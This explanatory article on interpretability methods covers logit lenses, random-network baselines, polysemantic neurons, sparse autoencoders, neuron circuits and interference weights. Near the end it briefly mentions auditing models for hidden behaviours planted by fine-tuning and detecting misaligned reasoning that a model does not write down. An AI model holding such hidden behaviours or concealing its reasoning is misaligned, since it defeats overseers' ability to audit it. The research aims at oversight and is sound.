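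In Llama, the lens found at most 7.8 per cent of capitals, even with steering. But Nadaf accepted the steered answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens had to show the answer's first token as the next token. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass the first test and could fail the second. This difference in scoring probably explains part of the 82-point gap.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the lens can miss information. Nadaf trained small neural networks to predict the answer from the residual stream and tested them on words they had not seen. These classifiers succeeded in five of the ten cases where steering worked and the lens failed. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the first letter of a word was among the classifier's top ten guesses 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.1 per cent for the lens. An identical classifier trained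 on shuffled answers as a control reached 34.6 per cent. So the stream contained information about the letter in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode. A classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the information, however.

The control also prevented a mistake about the colours of objects. The real classifiers had the answer in their top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time, which looks like success, but the shuffled controls did at least as well, because there are few colours and a classifier can learn which ones are common. Every method Nadaf tried failed to read the other five of the ten cases, three of which concerned colours, even though steering worked in all five.

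Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed only one of 14 gaps. This lens could only rescale and shift each entry of the stream. Unlike the full tuned lens, it could not undo a rotation, so the result leaves open whether a better lens would have found more.

### What do meaningless vectors and networks give?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and recommends running every method on networks that cannot contain the mechanism the method is meant to find.

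The simplest such network has the same architecture but random weights. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the result for the real model, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and let $T_1,\dots,T_B$ be the results for $B$ randomised models. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 randomised models, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If 3 out of 100 randomised models do at least as well as the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

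The paper's experiments tested classifiers instead of vocabulary readings. In one, classifiers used BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than the same classifiers on 100 random networks. In another, a linear model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The token embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the figure was still 38 per cent. The trained layers did only somewhat better, so most of the geographic information the linear model found was already in the embeddings.

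Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with descriptions of learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. The scores fell nearly to chance only when they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

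This makes sense if a token keeps the same embedding, because even random layers will then tend to turn it into similar vectors each time. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe, but it may not reflect anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The range of tokens a feature responded to was therefore more informative than its description score.

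The choice of baseline matters a great deal when testing a vocabulary reading. If we randomise the unembedding matrix as well as the layers before it, the top tokens will be arbitrary and almost any real reading will look impressive. Randomising only the layers between the embedding and the unembedding is a harder test, because the residual stream still contains the embedding of the current word. The lens may therefore show that word or related ones even though the network has computed nothing useful.

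### Testing one reading

Suppose a neuron's top tokens include "drinks", "coffee" and "tea". The following steps would test whether the neuron promotes words for drinks.

1. Write down the claim before testing it, including the layer and whether the neuron's activation has to be positive or negative. Choose about 20 other words for drinks that are not on the list, and use only these for the later measurements.
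2. Mix the neuron's list with lists from 100 other neurons in the same layer. Ask someone who doesn't know which is which to find the best theme in each, and calculate a p-value from the number of tokens that fit. If you found the neuron by searching the layer, correct for that. In GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 1 per cent would let through about 31 of a layer's 3,072 neurons by chance.
3. Set the neuron's activation to a high value that it reaches on ordinary text, and run the model on neutral prompts. Measure how much the logits of the 20 words rise compared with the average logit. Repeat this with other neurons, scaled so that they change the stream by the same amount.
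4. Find texts where the neuron is active and replace its activation with its average. The logits of the 20 words should fall, though later layers may compensate, as in the ablation tests of heads.
5. If the reading comes from the residual stream instead of a neuron's weights, check whether someone who sees only the prompt could produce the same words. If so, the reading is not evidence that the model has worked anything out.
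6. If the list is unreadable or the prediction fails, try a fitted lens and a trained classifier, with a shuffled control for the classifier, before concluding that the information is absent.

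## Are single neurons good units for the sum?

Single neurons appear to be much better units than most researchers believed in 2023, at least in recent models and when the neurons are strongly active. Splitting an MLP's output by neuron is exact, but the terms are useful only if we can understand them. Several studies from 2026 challenge the long-held assumption that we mostly can't. Critics reply that one prediction may still depend on hundreds of thousands of neurons, and that the results depend on which activations and texts researchers count.

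### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests. If this neuron adds 2 to a token's logit, we can't tell from that number which of these it was responding to.

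Attempts to describe neurons also went badly. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to describe neurons, and found only about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

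The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the text, such as being in Korean) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. Each neuron then belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three unrelated features. This works as long as few features are present at once. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 appears together with the feature for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, and the activations don't distinguish this combination of features from two others.

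Superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a further cause when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic.

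They explain this with a small example. Suppose text comes in four equally common kinds, each with its own next word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects one kind, the model gets that kind right and has to guess among three words for the rest, so its average loss is $\frac34 \ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects two kinds, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training will favour it.

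### Learned features and what they cost

If features are combinations of neurons, we could find the combinations and use them as the terms of the sum. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the vector $\alpha$ of a layer's activations as

$$\alpha \approx c + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its fixed direction and $c$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Multiplying both sides by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives each feature its own output vector, $W_{\text{out}}d_j$, so we can calculate its share of a logit as we would for a neuron. Bricken and colleagues extracted between 512 and 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons, depending on the autoencoder. In 2024, Anthropic researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet,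 a commercial model.

The drawback is that the sum is now approximate. In the one-layer example without normalisation, the MLP writes (−1, 3) and contributes 3 to token A's lead over token B. If the learned features add up to (−0.9, 2.6), they account for 2.6 of the 3, and the other 0.4 goes to an error term. Including the error term makes the sum exact again, but we have no interpretation for that term. Kamath and colleagues' attribution graphs had this kind of gap.

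Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list other problems with autoencoder features. In a larger autoencoder, one feature may split into several narrower ones, so the number of terms depends partly on the size we chose. A specific feature may also absorb part of a more general one. A feature for words beginning with S might stay off at "snake" because a feature for snakes activates instead. Researchers also have to spend extra compute to update the features as the model changes during training.

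Using directions as units also assumes that a direction means the same thing at every strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steered towards different tasks, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. These results show that doubling a vector can change what kind of effect it has on later layers, even though its direct contribution to a logit only doubles. Hewitt searched for these vectors, so they don't show that a model's own features behave this way. The concern applies to neurons as much as to learned features.

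### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether learned features are worth these costs. Their main task was to make verbs agree with subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by importance and 40 other pairs for the test. They kept the top-ranked units, set the rest to their averages, and measured how much of the logit difference $m$ between the two verb forms survived:

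$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{none}}$ is the logit difference when every unit is set to its average. If the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and $m_{\text{none}}$ is 0, then the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated only the circuit, to check that the other units couldn't perform the task without it.

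Earlier studies had found that neurons needed much larger circuits than learned features. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices. First, those studies treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, though that vector has no privileged basis. Circuits of actual hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller. Second, they mostly ranked units with integrated gradients. Switching to RelP, which holds the multipliers of nonlinear steps fixed, closed the remaining gap. About 100 neurons were then enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 the circuit was almost perfectly faithful. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at every token position.

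These circuits look small partly because the task is narrow. The sentences in each set have the same structure, so neurons held at their averages can still supply what the sentences have in common, and the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. There are also many more links between neurons than there are neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned the links as well, they needed about 100,000 to reach 80 per cent faithfulness.

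Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they rescaled one group at a time, five of the six groups changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions of this kind, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

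The groups match those that other researchers found using learned features in a different model, which is good evidence that neurons can reveal the same steps. But the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues chose them because they were readable. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

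### What a neuron adds

The vector that a neuron adds matters more for splitting a logit than the texts that activate the neuron, though most descriptions of neurons concern those texts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector makes more likely in the rest of the text.

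One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active when the expected output is the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it is the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic by the usual test, but it promotes "John" in both. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't include the name. A projection of the neuron's output vector that ignored the sign of the activation would also be misleading, because the neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative.

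Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This would remove much of the problem for direct logit attribution, because a neuron's share of the logit for "John" is still easy to understand even if the neuron promotes "John" in several unrelated contexts.

This figure is stronger evidence that neurons rarely promote two unrelated sets of words than that they rarely do two unrelated things. The lens doesn't detect most of the stream's content, so part of a neuron's output could carry a second concept that the lens misses.

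Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This matters because fitted lenses need a separate correction for each layer, which could suggest that each layer uses its own coordinates. If neurons in different layers write in similar coordinates, we can compare their contributions more directly.

Their third finding was that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact spread over many neurons can therefore still be readable. This fits the additive account of factual recall.

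In the companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in safety work. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything or using labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into models. These results show that some neurons are useful, but many others could still be unreadable.

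### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata makes the broadest claim for neurons in an October 2026 essay described on its first page as a "working hypothesis". Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

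Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, also argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network with a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata retrained the network with more modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100 per cent.

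For most of the remaining mixed neurons, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to cases close to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final result might call the neuron polysemantic, but the earlier stages show how these inputs are connected.

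The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against relying on the exact number. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and we could count this as one job or three. With enough ingenuity, we can link almost any two topics, so a fair count needs a rule set in advance.

The measuring tool can also make neurons seem less coherent than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat". Cammarata's tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

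The essay had a mixed reception, and the news report on it quotes several researchers' objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of leading models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because we could have a correct short label for 90 per cent of neurons and still know very little about how they work together to produce an answer.

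### How many neurons does a prediction need?

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested some of these claims more precisely on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the chosen experts in a layer together have 4,096 neurons. When they kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

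This is their main answer to the complaint that neuron descriptions ignore weak activations. If the model can do nearly as well without them, a description that covers only the strong ones may be enough. But a small average increase in loss can hide large increases on a few tokens. In a model with a loss of 2, an increase of 2.9 per cent is 0.058 per token. Spread evenly, this would lower the probability of each correct token by about 6 per cent. If the whole increase came from one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the correct answer about 330 times less likely. The weak activations could therefore still be essential for rare or difficult predictions.

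The result also depends on which neurons we count and how we rank them. Tigges and colleagues left the model's shared expert intact. When inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted that expert's neurons too, the share of active neurons that the same rule keeps rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowered the share to 12 per cent.

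inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up in every family.

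| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, this is about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, which is too many terms for anyone to read one by one. But a rising count doesn't mean that each neuron is harder to understand, because a larger model also makes better predictions and may need more neurons to do so.

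The contrast with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons is smaller than it looks. Keeping the loss low on ordinary text requires accurate probabilities for many possible words at every position, while choosing between "does" and "do" depends on one logit difference. Arora and colleagues also set the unused neurons to their averages, whereas the other two studies set them to zero, which is usually more disruptive. A short list of neurons may be enough to answer a narrow question even if reproducing the whole prediction takes a very long one.

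Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal effect. Grouping by mode makes it less subjective what counts as one job, because two topics belong together if the model handles them in the same way. The researchers still have to decide how similar two patterns must be. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and argue only that a short description can cover a neuron's important activations.

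They used AI agents to write the descriptions and tested them in three ways.

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- It also used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could restore.
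- From the description, a language model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass because a rough idea of the topic is usually enough to rule out random text. The second gives much better evidence because the predicted activations have to replace the neuron's real ones inside the model. The third shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron, though other things may drive it too.

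All these results could depend on the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that safety researchers need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to break a model's safeguards, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description should also predict the model's behaviour better than a person could from reading the prompt alone. These are good tests because a neuron with a clear role in ordinary web text might behave differently on a malicious prompt.

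In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron may also seem selective just because the router never sends it the tokens that go to other experts. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the sorting. One could reply that the router is part of the model, so its sorting is part of how the neuron works. inneratom-ai has not yet run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

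### Interference between weights

A sum can also be confusing when we understand its units perfectly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show this in a one-layer model with no normalisation and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each token's embedding directly affects every token's logit, which gives about 16.8 million weights, one for each pair of tokens. But the embedding and unembedding matrices contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each weight separately, and a change that improves some will alter others. Turner and colleagues call a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

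When the text ends in "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". The last token is "IN", and the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The direct path, the attention heads and the MLP each score a different wrong token highest, but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

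To find out which weights matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the predicted probabilities:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ holds the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is taken over tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities $p$. If a weight affects only one token, the variance is $p(1-p)a^2$. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 gives an effectiveness of 0.0002, while adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.105. The second contribution is half as large but about 500 times as effective.

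They also measured each weight's helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. In the artificial networks of *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), this measure could identify the weights that belonged to the intended circuit. In the one-layer transformer, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it helped. For example, a learned feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script.

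A projection can rank "utions" among a vector's top tokens even if that token never has a real chance of coming next. So before interpreting a top token, we should check that it has an appreciable probability in the texts where the neuron or feature is active.

Removing the ineffective weights helps, but many would remain. Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with learned features and wrote out every direct weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into one with 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01, but nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, so tens of millions would remain. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, might provide 90 per cent of the total helpfulness.

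The "utions" weight connects one token directly to another, without going through a neuron or learned feature, so better units for the MLP would not remove it. It is also not evidence that neurons are polysemantic. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that the two sides may both be partly right, with superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the stream, which has far fewer entries than the model has neurons. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that a model would gain too little from correcting the errors.

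Linsefors's remaining argument relies on a third kind of unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. Linsefors points out that this method found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more. This is relevant evidence only if the method finds all the components. Turner and colleagues also expect the components found by such methods to interfere with each other, because they still communicate through the residual stream.

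Olah and colleagues consider interference a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one prompt. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of units would leave fewer weights to interpret. However, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.
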